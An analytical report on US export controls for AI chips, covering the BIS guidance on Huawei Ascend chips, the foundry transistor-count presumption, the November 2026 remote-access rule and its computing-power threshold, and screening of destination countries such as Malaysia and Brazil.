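Whether a chip meets the 3A090 limits is mostly arithmetic. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,480, far above the limit of 4,800. Huawei said in September 2025 that its newer Ascend 950, planned for 2026, would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 8,000. The 950 was not on the May 2025 list, but BIS's reasoning covers every Chinese chip that meets the limits. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) also concluded that the guidance probably reached comparable Chinese chips.

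BIS cited category 3A090 as a whole, so the guidance, read literally, also covers the less powerful data-centre chips in paragraph b and Chinese high-bandwidth memory in paragraph c.

There is good evidence that the older Ascend chips were made using US technology. According to a letter to BIS from the House Select Committee on China (2026), the research firm TechInsights found in October 2024 that TSMC had made a key part of the 910B and 910C. TSMC's factories depend on American equipment, and Huawei had been under a strict US ban since 2020. For chips that SMIC makes in China, BIS has to rely more on inference to show that US technology was used. That inference is reasonable today because SMIC built its production lines with a good deal of American equipment, but it will weaken as Chinese toolmakers replace foreign ones.

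BIS issues the licences, so it presumably knows whether it ever authorised Huawei to have these chips made. Yet it wrote only that a violation was likely and told buyers to ask their suppliers. Sellers can also still lawfully supply some 3A090 chips to China under a licence exception, for instance because the chips weren't designed for data centres. Peter Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, points this out in a law journal article (Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*). The exception doesn't help Huawei, because its Ascend 910 chips are data-centre products and its place on the Entity List creates a separate licence requirement. It could help a smaller Chinese designer that is not on the list.

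### What "knowledge" and "presumption" mean

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so BIS could try to give companies that knowledge through a public announcement. Once BIS had said that violations were highly probable, every company dealing in these chips arguably had the knowledge that General Prohibition 10 requires.

This was a fairly new way to use the rule. Lichtenbaum explains that BIS had mostly applied General Prohibition 10 to companies that reported their own mistakes. A company that found it had exported an item unlawfully could do nothing further with it until BIS granted a waiver. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS began publishing lists of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of US controls. A mechanic in any country who then serviced a listed aircraft could hardly claim not to have known about the apparent violation.

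Lichtenbaum is right that the chip guidance follows the same logic, but its evidence is less direct. BIS identified particular aircraft and said each had made a flight that needed a licence. For chips, it named three models and a general class, and inferred the violation from how companies usually make such products. A buyer of an Ascend 910C would find that inference hard to dispute, but a buyer of an unlisted chip from an obscure Chinese designer would have more grounds to challenge it.

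BIS tells anyone who plans to deal in such a chip to confirm with the supplier beforehand that both sending the production technology to the factory and returning the chip are authorised. Lichtenbaum expects that a company unable to show authorisation may be found liable.

BIS would probably approach a case that way, but guidance is not a regulation and can't create a new offence. To impose a penalty, BIS would normally have to prove that the chip was subject to the EAR, that a violation had occurred and that the company knew. Announcing a presumption on its website should not relieve BIS of that burden. To put a foreign company on the Entity List, BIS needs only reasonable cause based on specific facts.

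Lawyers have nonetheless treated the guidance as almost binding. BIS sometimes sends an individual company an "is informed" letter, which tells only that company that it needs a licence for a certain product. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the guidance as, in effect, an "is informed" letter to the whole industry.

It is unclear whether BIS has penalised anyone for using an Ascend chip. Lichtenbaum, writing three months after the guidance appeared, describes warnings to industry but mentions no penalties. A lack of early cases would not prove much, because export cases are slow. According to the House Select Committee on China, TSMC still faced only a potential penalty in August 2026 over chips it had made in 2023 and 2024.

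### Lenders, parts makers and software companies

General Prohibition 10 covers financing and storage in addition to buying and selling, so it can apply to a bank that lends money for Ascend servers or a warehouse that holds them. Even negotiating such dealings can be a violation. Freshfields warn that the guidance could affect logistics companies, financial institutions and universities as well as data centres.

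BIS officials have gone further in conversation than in writing. According to Lichtenbaum, they told industry groups that they would regard most activities connected with a Chinese 3A090 chip as raising a problem. They gave two examples:

- A company exports a part that somebody else will build into a server containing such a chip.
- A software company provides an update for a computer that uses such a chip, and the update supports the chip. The officials would count this as servicing it.

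Lichtenbaum reasonably objects that the legal basis for this is unclear. The prohibition concerns dealings in the item involved in the violation, but a company that sells cooling fans to a server maker deals in fans, which nobody exported unlawfully. He suggests that BIS publish and explain its interpretation. Until it does, a cautious supplier has reason to ask whether its customers use Chinese AI chips and to avoid those that do. Those customers could then lose access to ordinary American software and parts even if BIS brings no case against anyone.

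### From "anywhere in the world" to "risks"

The first announcement was blunter than the guidance. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported on 13 May that the Commerce Department had said using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then replaced the press release, and the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted the new version on 16 May. The revised release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May but refers only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using Chinese chips.

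Under the first wording, every use of an Ascend chip was a violation. The revised wording follows General Prohibition 10, under which a use is a violation only if someone had already broken the rules and the user knew it.

The revision changed much less for buyers. The guidance still covered companies everywhere, and a company in Jakarta that wants to use an Ascend chip still can't easily find out how Huawei obtained it. On 19 May, after the revision, Crowell & Moring were still telling clients that the three chips were off limits to everyone, American or not. The Chinese government responded to the guidance by warning that companies that helped carry it out could break Chinese law.

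### Malaysia's Ascend servers

An early test came on 19 May 2025, when Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first outside China to run Ascend-powered AI servers on a national scale. She spoke of 3,000 units by 2026, in a project led by the Malaysian company Skyvast. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, took the news as proof that a complete Chinese AI supply system had reached the market.

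Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei the next day without giving a reason. The trade ministry then distanced the government from the project and described it as a private venture. Huawei said that it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the Malaysian government had not bought any.

The Malaysian government withdrew its public support for the project but did not ban Ascend servers. The guidance was six days old when Teo spoke and may have prompted the withdrawal, but nobody in the government gave that explanation. Malaysia had other reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington, since the two were negotiating over tariffs and Malaysia's data-centre boom depended on Nvidia chips. It is unclear how many Ascend servers Huawei could have delivered.

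### Why chip factories must presume that a chip is controlled

The second sourcing rule covers factories that make chips for other companies. It followed the discovery of TSMC-made silicon in Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the House Select Committee on China, the Chinese design firm Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. The committee calls Sophgo a Huawei front company, but Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC faces a potential penalty of $1 billion in the case.

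The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already told factories to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025, it described several gaps in that advice. Chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could also order dies (the individual pieces of silicon) that each looked harmless and have another company package them into one powerful chip. Factories often could not check a chip's performance, because their contracts barred them from studying the design files or the files didn't readily show how fast the chip would be.

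So BIS stopped relying on customers' declarations about performance. Factories and packaging companies must now presume that a logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and was designed for data centres if it was made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or if it has non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. The presumption covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI data centres, including processors for phones and cars.

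The factory can rebut the presumption if BIS trusts the designer or, in some cases, by counting transistors. BIS defines a die's approximate transistor count as the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, multiplied by the die's area. The packager adds up the counts for all the dies in a package, so a designer cannot evade the rule by splitting a large chip into smaller dies.

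The normal limit is 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. These are the ways to rebut the presumption, with their availability to an independent designer in Malaysia or Brazil:

| Way to rebut the presumption | Main condition | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | BIS has vetted and listed the designer | Open on application | Open on application |
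| Authorised designer | Headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries, mostly US allies, and reports to BIS through the factory | Closed | Closed |
| Packaging by the factory itself | The factory attests that the count is below the limit | Open | Closed |
| Packaging by an approved company | The packager attests that the count is below the limit | Open | Closed |

The original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple, MediaTek and Sony. None had its headquarters in Malaysia or Brazil. Other designers from trusted places received temporary "authorised" status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) lets a designer keep this status after 31 December 2026 only if it has applied for approval, and the status ends 180 days after the designer applies. BIS expected the extension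 to lead to about 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

For a while it was unclear whether factories had to follow the rule, because the worldwide licence requirement behind the presumption came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to confirm that the factory rule was still in force. He wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other factories were still following it, but he feared that they might stop. The November rule kept the presumption and made it stricter.

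### The November 2026 change for Malaysian and Brazilian designers

Morrison Foerster explain that, under the remote access rule, the ways to rebut the presumption depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The South Korean reporter 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a transistor count from the factory or an approved packager no longer suffices if the designer or its parent is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. In those cases, only the designer's own status can rebut the presumption.

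According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a disguised company in Southeast Asia, keeping each order below the transistor limit and having a Korean or Taiwanese factory make AI chips for them. The Sophgo case shows that the concern is real, although Sophgo was openly Chinese and the earlier rule had already made its method much harder. A vetted packager's transistor count does not depend on the designer's honesty, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must think either that such counts can miss something or that it should vet the companies themselves. In the rule, BIS emphasises the second reason and says that it wants oversight of companies from these countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

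A small firm in Penang might design a security camera chip with 3 billion transistors, no high-bandwidth memory and a TPP far below the AI limits, which TSMC makes on a 16-nanometre process. Until November 2026, TSMC could package the chip in Taiwan, attest to the transistor count and ship it to Penang without a licence. Now TSMC has to treat it as a 3A090.a chip, which needs a licence to go to Malaysia. BIS's licence exception for chip manufacturing doesn't remove that requirement, because in January 2025 BIS restricted its use for 3A090.a chips to those from approved or authorised designers.

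The firm has a few options:

- It can apply to become an approved designer. US officials will examine its ownership, its record and its safeguards against diversion, as well as Malaysia's own export controls. A refusal does not bar it from later licences.
- TSMC can apply for a licence to ship the camera chip as though it were an AI chip.
- The firm can redesign the chip for an older process with planar transistors, at some cost in speed and power consumption.

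Moving the head office to Tokyo would not be enough if the designers stayed in Penang, because location counts as well as ownership.

This will affect small firms most. Designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor-count routes, according to 이, who also expects Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging companies to suffer. The presumption also matters for Malaysia, whose government agreed in March 2025 to pay Arm, a British chip-design company, $250 million over ten years for designs and training, so that the country could move from packaging other companies' chips to designing its own. Oppstar in Penang, one of Malaysia's best-known design houses, started out with 16-nanometre designs (Chou, 2026, *Oppstar grows ASIC design ties with Japan, South Korea clientele*), and the presumption begins at exactly that size. Oppstar also designs chips for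 other companies, including a Japanese customer, and it is unclear whether BIS would treat Oppstar or the customer as the designer.

The result is somewhat odd for Brazil. BIS's original list of 24 approved packagers includes a Brazilian company, HT Micron, and a Malaysian one, KESM. HT Micron's transistor count can still support a chip from a designer in Chile, but not one from a designer in Brazil.

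A firm could not easily avoid these restrictions by using a Chinese factory. The presumption applies to factories everywhere, although BIS would have more trouble enforcing it against SMIC than against TSMC. If a Malaysian firm had SMIC make a chip powerful enough to meet the 3A090 limits, the May 2025 guidance would apply to the firm's customers, because the guidance covers chips that Chinese companies either develop or produce.

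## Renting computing power to Chinese companies

Most US chip controls apply when somebody makes, sells or ships a chip. But a Chinese company can use a chip without owning it or taking delivery. For example, it can open an account with a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, send its data over the internet and get back a trained model. US export law generally allowed this until 19 November 2026, when the remote access rule began to require a licence for large rentals.

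### Why renting escaped the controls

Under the EAR, an export normally takes place when an item leaves the United States or when somebody releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. A cloud customer receives neither the chip nor its design, so BIS had left rented computing power outside its rules since 2009. It treated hosted software similarly. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that a company could let foreigners use software on its US server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

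This approach suits goods that are useful only to whoever holds them, such as a missile part, but it works poorly for AI chips because a company can train the same model on rented chips as on its own.

The older licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent did not close the gap. If a Shenzhen company wanted H200 servers for its own data centre in Malaysia, the seller needed a licence and BIS would presume denial. But if an independent Malaysian firm bought the same servers and rented all of them to the Shenzhen company, the seller needed no licence on the usual reading, because the buyer was Malaysian.

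There were reasons to treat renting chips differently from selling them. An operator can cut off a tenant, but a chip sold to China is hard to recover. A tenant also can't take the chip apart or pass it to a military laboratory. But these safeguards depend on an honest operator. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. It could do this lawfully, but US officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

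### Earlier proposals

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for American companies that rent out computing power. These companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and find out who really owned the accounts. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would mainly have given the government information, although the department could then have restricted particular customers or countries. It would not have covered a Malaysian operator that owned its servers and rented them out directly. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reports on AI training. He left in place his own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks.

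On 13 May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement warning that its existing "catch-all" controls could apply to chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. These controls require a licence for items that would otherwise not need one if the seller knows that they will support a forbidden use, in this case weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes the statement as a quiet expansion of the controls. By announcing that Chinese customers might be training models for such uses, BIS made it easier to argue later that a data centre knew what its chips were supporting.

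The statement still did not affect most commercial rentals. An operator whose tenant was training a shopping assistant had little reason to suspect a weapons programme, and the catch-all controls did not apply without that knowledge.

The government also put conditions on individual licences. When it announced chip sales to certain Middle Eastern countries, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China also required customer screening. But these conditions applied only to companies that needed a licence, and at the time most operators in Malaysia and Singapore did not need one.

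In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access directly, much as it controls exports. Lawler told Congress that renting through the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US restrictions. By mid-November 2026 the bill had passed the House, according to ABC News. To become law, it would also need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

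The administration was divided over whether to write its own rule. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites Axios reporting that the Commerce Department held off for about a year, although the Treasury pressed for action and Trump approved it three times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly feared that new limits would worsen trade tensions with China.

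When the rule finally appeared, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department also skipped the usual round of public comment before a rule takes effect, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

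### What section 744.24 covers

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer a chip if the party doing so knows that a data centre will use it to supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is an export.

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the AI chips in category 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in category 4A090. It also covers products that meet the same performance limits but that BIS classifies elsewhere, for instance because they contain encryption. Related software and technology fall under the control as well.

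The data centre can be in any country, so a sale to Frankfurt or Johor can need a licence. However, the control appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia is never exported, and the EAR defines an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. If that reading is right, a Chinese company can still rent the same chips in Virginia without a licence under this section. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS power over such rentals.

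The restriction applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability is enough. A distributor that sells 2,000 chips to an operator whose investor brochure names a Beijing AI company as its main customer would find it hard to claim it didn't know. A distributor that made sensible checks and found no sign of a Chinese tenant should be safe if one arrives a year later.

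A customer counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The owner's nationality doesn't matter, so a start-up based in Jakarta doesn't count merely because its founder is a Chinese citizen. The control covers "direct or indirect" access, so an operator can't avoid it by renting to an Irish reseller that passes the computing power on to a customer in Beijing.

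The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check for any ownership or control by persons in these countries, which is broader than the licence test. For example, a Dutch company that is 20% owned by a Chinese investor should attract attention in these checks, but it would not normally trigger the licence requirement if its headquarters are in Amsterdam and it has no Chinese parent.

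**Later changes of use.** An operator may buy chips for local customers and later find a Chinese tenant. Nothing crosses a border, but the change of use counts as an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the data centre's owner, its operator or someone else, needs a licence before supplying more than the permitted amount. Covering later transfers makes the control much harder to avoid than if it applied only on the day of sale.

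A company that knows of the prohibited use can't rely on the usual de minimis exemption for foreign products with little US content. According to Morrison Foerster, knowledge at any point in the supply chain is enough to rule out the exemption.

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion could matter a great deal to companies such as ByteDance, whose main products depend on recommendations.

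Restrictions on what Chinese companies do with rented computing power may also be hard to enforce. The same servers can run a recommender system and then train a language model, and many operators can't see what their tenants run. An operator would probably have to rely on a promise in the contract, backed by whatever usage records it keeps.

BIS will judge licence applications for rentals case by case. An independent operator that wants to rent H200s in Malaysia to a Chinese company therefore faces no presumption of denial, although the Chinese company would face one if it wanted to own the same chips there. BIS may prefer the rental because the operator can report on the tenant and disconnect it.

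A data centre that already supplied more than the threshold to Chinese companies before the rule was published has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to get a licence. As the rule is written, a pending application is not enough. If the data centre carries on without a licence, it may "face future export restrictions".

That is a softer threat than BIS makes elsewhere, probably because an operator who continues an old contract doesn't export anything or change how it uses its chips, so it is hard to identify a transfer that needs a licence. BIS can still hurt the operator by refusing its next shipment. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, which leaves four weeks to make changes before the deadline for existing services.

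### The threshold in chips and racks

A data centre supplies a "significant" amount of computing power once Chinese companies have access to more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. To find the total, the operator adds up the TPP of the chips to which they have access:

Aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP per chip

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the operator can supply 757 of them (11,984,824) without a licence under this section, but not 758 (12,000,656). Inquisitr reports a similar estimate from TechCrunch of about 750 chips. The following limits for other chips are based on the makers' published speeds, excluding the extra speed that Nvidia and AMD advertise for data with many zeros.

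| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Equipment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 at 16 bits | 20,918 | 574 | 72 eight-chip servers |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 334 | 42 eight-chip servers |
| Nvidia GB200, in a 72-chip rack | 5,000 at 8 bits | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks |
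| Nvidia GB300, in a 72-chip rack | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks |

At four servers per rack, 95 H200 servers fill 24 racks. Three racks of GB300s exceed the same threshold. TPP uses a chip's best result at any bit length, and the GB300 is especially fast at 4 bits, so it is not four times as fast as an H200 at every task.

A single rack of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips may be enough. Nvidia advertises 3.6 million trillion 4-bit operations per second per rack for running finished models, which would give a TPP of 14.4 million. Its figure for training is about 2.5 million trillion, or roughly 10 million TPP. Which figure BIS would use is unclear.

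TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done, so a tenant that rents 800 H200s for one day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years does not. Counting a tenant's TPP is fairly simple when it has its own block of servers, but it is much less clear how to count it when hundreds of customers take turns on the same chips in a shared cloud.

It is also uncertain whether an operator must add together the computing power it supplies to its Chinese customers. In the introduction to the rule, BIS refers to access for "an entity", which suggests that each customer might count separately. Morrison Foerster, however, writes of computing power supplied to such "companies" and advises operators to consider keeping these customers' computing power separate from that of other customers. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together.

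### Three cases

A Singaporean operator owns 4,000 H200s and rents 700 of them to a company in Hangzhou, its only Chinese customer. The tenant has access to 11,082,400 TPP, so section 744.24 does not require a licence. The other 3,300 chips don't count because the test covers only computing power that Chinese companies can use. The operator may still need a licence to import more chips, under the separate requirement for Singapore.

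If the tenant rented another 60 chips, its total would rise to 12,032,320 TPP, just over the threshold. The operator would need a licence first, even though the chips are already in Singapore, because letting the tenant use them would change their end use. Replacing the tenant's old chips could have the same effect. If the operator replaced the 700 H200s with 216 GB300s, the tenant would have fewer than a third as many chips but 12,960,000 TPP.

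The Hangzhou company wants 800 H200s, and the operator offers 400 in Singapore and 400 across the border in Johor. Each site supplies 6,332,800 TPP, far below the threshold, but together they supply 12,665,600. The operator needs a licence if these are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that run as one system because their connections, including digital ones, let them pool equipment, share work and keep copies of the same data.

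If a single system assigns the tenant's jobs to whichever site has room and keeps the tenant's data at both, the sites are almost certainly linked. If each site has its own management system and the tenant must use them as separate services, the operator has a good argument that they are not linked. Most arrangements fall between the two. A large cloud company normally connects all its sites, and copying a customer's files to a second site as a backup might or might not be enough to make the sites linked.

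The tenant could instead rent 400 chips from each of two unrelated operators. Neither would exceed the threshold, and they might not know about each other. In principle, a Chinese company could rent 7,570 H200s by taking 757 from each of ten operators. It would struggle to train one large model across all of them, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. It could still use them to run finished models or many smaller experiments. The threshold therefore limits single large training runs more than it limits the total computing power a Chinese company can rent.

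For example, a German operator might rent 2,000 H200s to a German company in Frankfurt whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Even if the tenant has German managers, pays German taxes and uses the chips only in Germany, it counts as Chinese under section 744.24. The chips' combined TPP of 31,664,000 is more than two and a half times the threshold. If the operator buys new chips for this tenant, the seller needs a licence. If the operator uses chips it already has, the operator needs one. If the service began before the rule's publication, the operator has until 17 February 2027.

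If the German company instead rents only the building, power and cooling and brings its own servers, the chips are going to a company with a Chinese parent. Sellers have needed a licence for that since November 2023. If nobody obtained one, a landlord that knowingly stores or services the servers could also breach General Prohibition 10. The form of the lease therefore determines which rule applies and how BIS reviews the application. The German company would probably have a better chance of using the chips if the operator owned them.

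### The government's reasons and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that if a Chinese company needs a licence to receive a large number of chips, it should also need one to use them remotely. BIS says this much computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, and it mentions weapons development, cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation.

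The argument that renting chips is like buying them is persuasive for training. A company that rents 10,000 chips for six months can keep the finished model after the lease ends and run it on Chinese chips, so cutting off its access after training doesn't stop it from using the model. The argument is weaker for running models, because the company needs computing power every day and the operator can stop supplying it. BIS nevertheless applies the same threshold to both uses.

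The dispute over earlier deployments could be the most expensive for operators. Morrison Foerster write that the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese companies remotely. One disputed point is how far the older licence requirement extended. BIS describes it as covering chips exported "for" companies with a Chinese parent. If that includes chips an operator buys to rent to such a company, some past deliveries needed a licence that nobody obtained. General Prohibition 10 could then make it risky to repair, finance or keep using the servers.

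Operators can answer that BIS had said since 2009 that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. They can also point to guidance from June 2026 in which, according to Crowell & Moring, BIS told genuine data-centre operators that until further notice they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips. But that assurance covered only operators whose activities were consistent with the EAR, and the two sides may dispute whether they were.

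The facts of each deal should matter. An operator that bought servers for the general market and later found a Chinese tenant has a strong defence. The defence is weaker if the operator ordered the servers to a Chinese company's specification, with that company's money, and gave it control of them for their whole working life, because that looks a lot like buying on the company's behalf. BIS would have a better case if it pursued only the second kind of deal.

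The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, although BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a "rule" that could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress, according to a note by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). An operator that imported chips without a licence during those 18 months may therefore have relied on a promise with doubtful legal force. The firm expects little practical effect because the office can't make BIS enforce anything, and a government that has now repealed the rule is unlikely to punish companies for ignoring it.

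Another objection is that the threshold is too low. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H200 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to exceed the threshold draw up to about one megawatt. A large AI data centre uses hundreds of megawatts, so an operator could need a licence to rent out less than 1% of such a site to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies address both the threshold and the method of adding up sites in their comments.

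Yet a Chinese company could stay below the threshold with 757 H200s and still train a model that was among the world's best openly available ones two years ago. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H200 at 8 and 16 bits. The same training would take about 3,680 hours, or five months, on 757 H200s. A much higher threshold would spare operators paperwork but defeat much of the rule's purpose.

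The stronger complaint is that the threshold is fixed while chips keep improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips doubled about every 17 months. If that continues, the number of new chips an operator can rent out below the threshold will halve at the same rate. BIS could raise the threshold from time to time, but each increase would let tenants train stronger models.

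Operators also object that they can't always identify a customer's parent company. A customer may be a new company in Dubai owned by another in the British Virgin Islands, where outsiders can't easily find out who the shareholders are. A reseller may refuse to name its customers. It can also be unclear where a company is headquartered, for example when a company founded in Beijing has moved its registered office to Singapore but kept most of its managers in China.

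This is less of a problem than it would be for ordinary cloud accounts because the threshold is large. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, 758 H200s cost about $16.6 million a year to rent. An operator signing a contract that large would normally check who is paying, and it can refuse a customer that won't identify its owners. The knowledge test also protects an operator that checks carefully and is still deceived.

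Smaller accounts are harder to screen because a Chinese company could open a dozen of them through different resellers. If BIS later traced them to the same parent, the operator would have to show that it had not ignored warning signs. The operator would lose relatively little by refusing a small customer with Chinese shareholders, but it could lose future chip shipments if it made a mistake. Some operators will therefore probably turn away customers the rule allows them to serve.

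## How buyers and destinations are screened

A company that sells AI chips has to check the destination country, the recipient and how the recipient will use the chips. Any of the three can mean that the sale needs a US licence. Most sales to Malaysia now need one, even if the buyer has no link with China. A sale to a company in Frankfurt needs one if the company's parent is in Shenzhen, although Germany is not on any US list of risky destinations. A sale to a German-owned data centre in the same city may also need one if the data centre plans to rent most of the chips to the Shenzhen company.

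Destination countries are the easiest to screen because the seller nearly always knows where it is sending the servers. But a country-wide rule applies equally to hospitals and smugglers. The US government cares most about how the servers are used, which is also the hardest thing to check from outside.

### Tiers and caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was an attempt to sort the whole world by country. Hmaidi and Chang, in *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress*, describe its three tiers:

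- The United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy AI chips without restriction.
- About 120 countries in the middle tier, including Malaysia, Brazil and Austria, faced national quotas.
- China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries remained barred.

The standard quota for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 49,900 H200s. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H200s) without a licence, and these small orders did not count towards the quota. A government could double its country's quota by agreeing to match US export controls and security standards, and data-centre companies could apply for trusted status, which came with their own, much larger allowances.

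Hmaidi and Chang explain that the quotas were meant to discourage countries from passing chips to China, because any chip that left would come out of a limited national supply. That incentive is weaker for a company than for a government. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur would keep the whole profit from an unlawful sale, while the loss would fall on everyone else in Malaysia who wanted chips. The quotas would therefore have worked only where the government was able and willing to police its companies.

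They also caused resentment among US allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although all belong to a single market. Hmaidi and Chang give the example of a cloud company that has customers in Austria but might have put its data centre in Germany to avoid needing a permit.

None of this took effect. The trade-law note *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* gives 15 May 2025 as the date from which exporters would have had to follow most of the rule, but BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce it.

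### The five countries added in November 2026

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil covers far fewer countries than the AI Diffusion Rule would have, but it is stricter for buyers in them. A data centre in Vienna, which would have competed for a share of Austria's quota under that rule, can now buy H200s without a licence as long as it has no Chinese parent and does not plan large rentals to Chinese companies. If a start-up in Penang wants 800 H200s, the seller now needs a licence for even the first chip. The order comes to 12.7 million TPP, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the start-up import each year without a licence.

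The new requirement has no national quota, so BIS can approve or refuse an order of any size based on how much it trusts the buyer. This is a more sensible way to stop diversion than counting chips. But under a quota, an operator knew how many chips its country could expect. Now an operator in Johor planning a building for 2028 has to guess how officials will treat its applications then.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not explained its choice of countries very well. The rule cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in one part and an "unacceptable" risk in another, which are different standards. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country account of its evidence. A busy port or a large electronics industry doesn't show that a government tolerates smuggling.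 A week after releasing the rule, BIS put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List because it feared diversion, which gives some idea of its concerns in those countries but doesn't explain why it chose Brazil.

BIS also says that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It will consider these penalties:

- restrictions on imports from the country
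- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved

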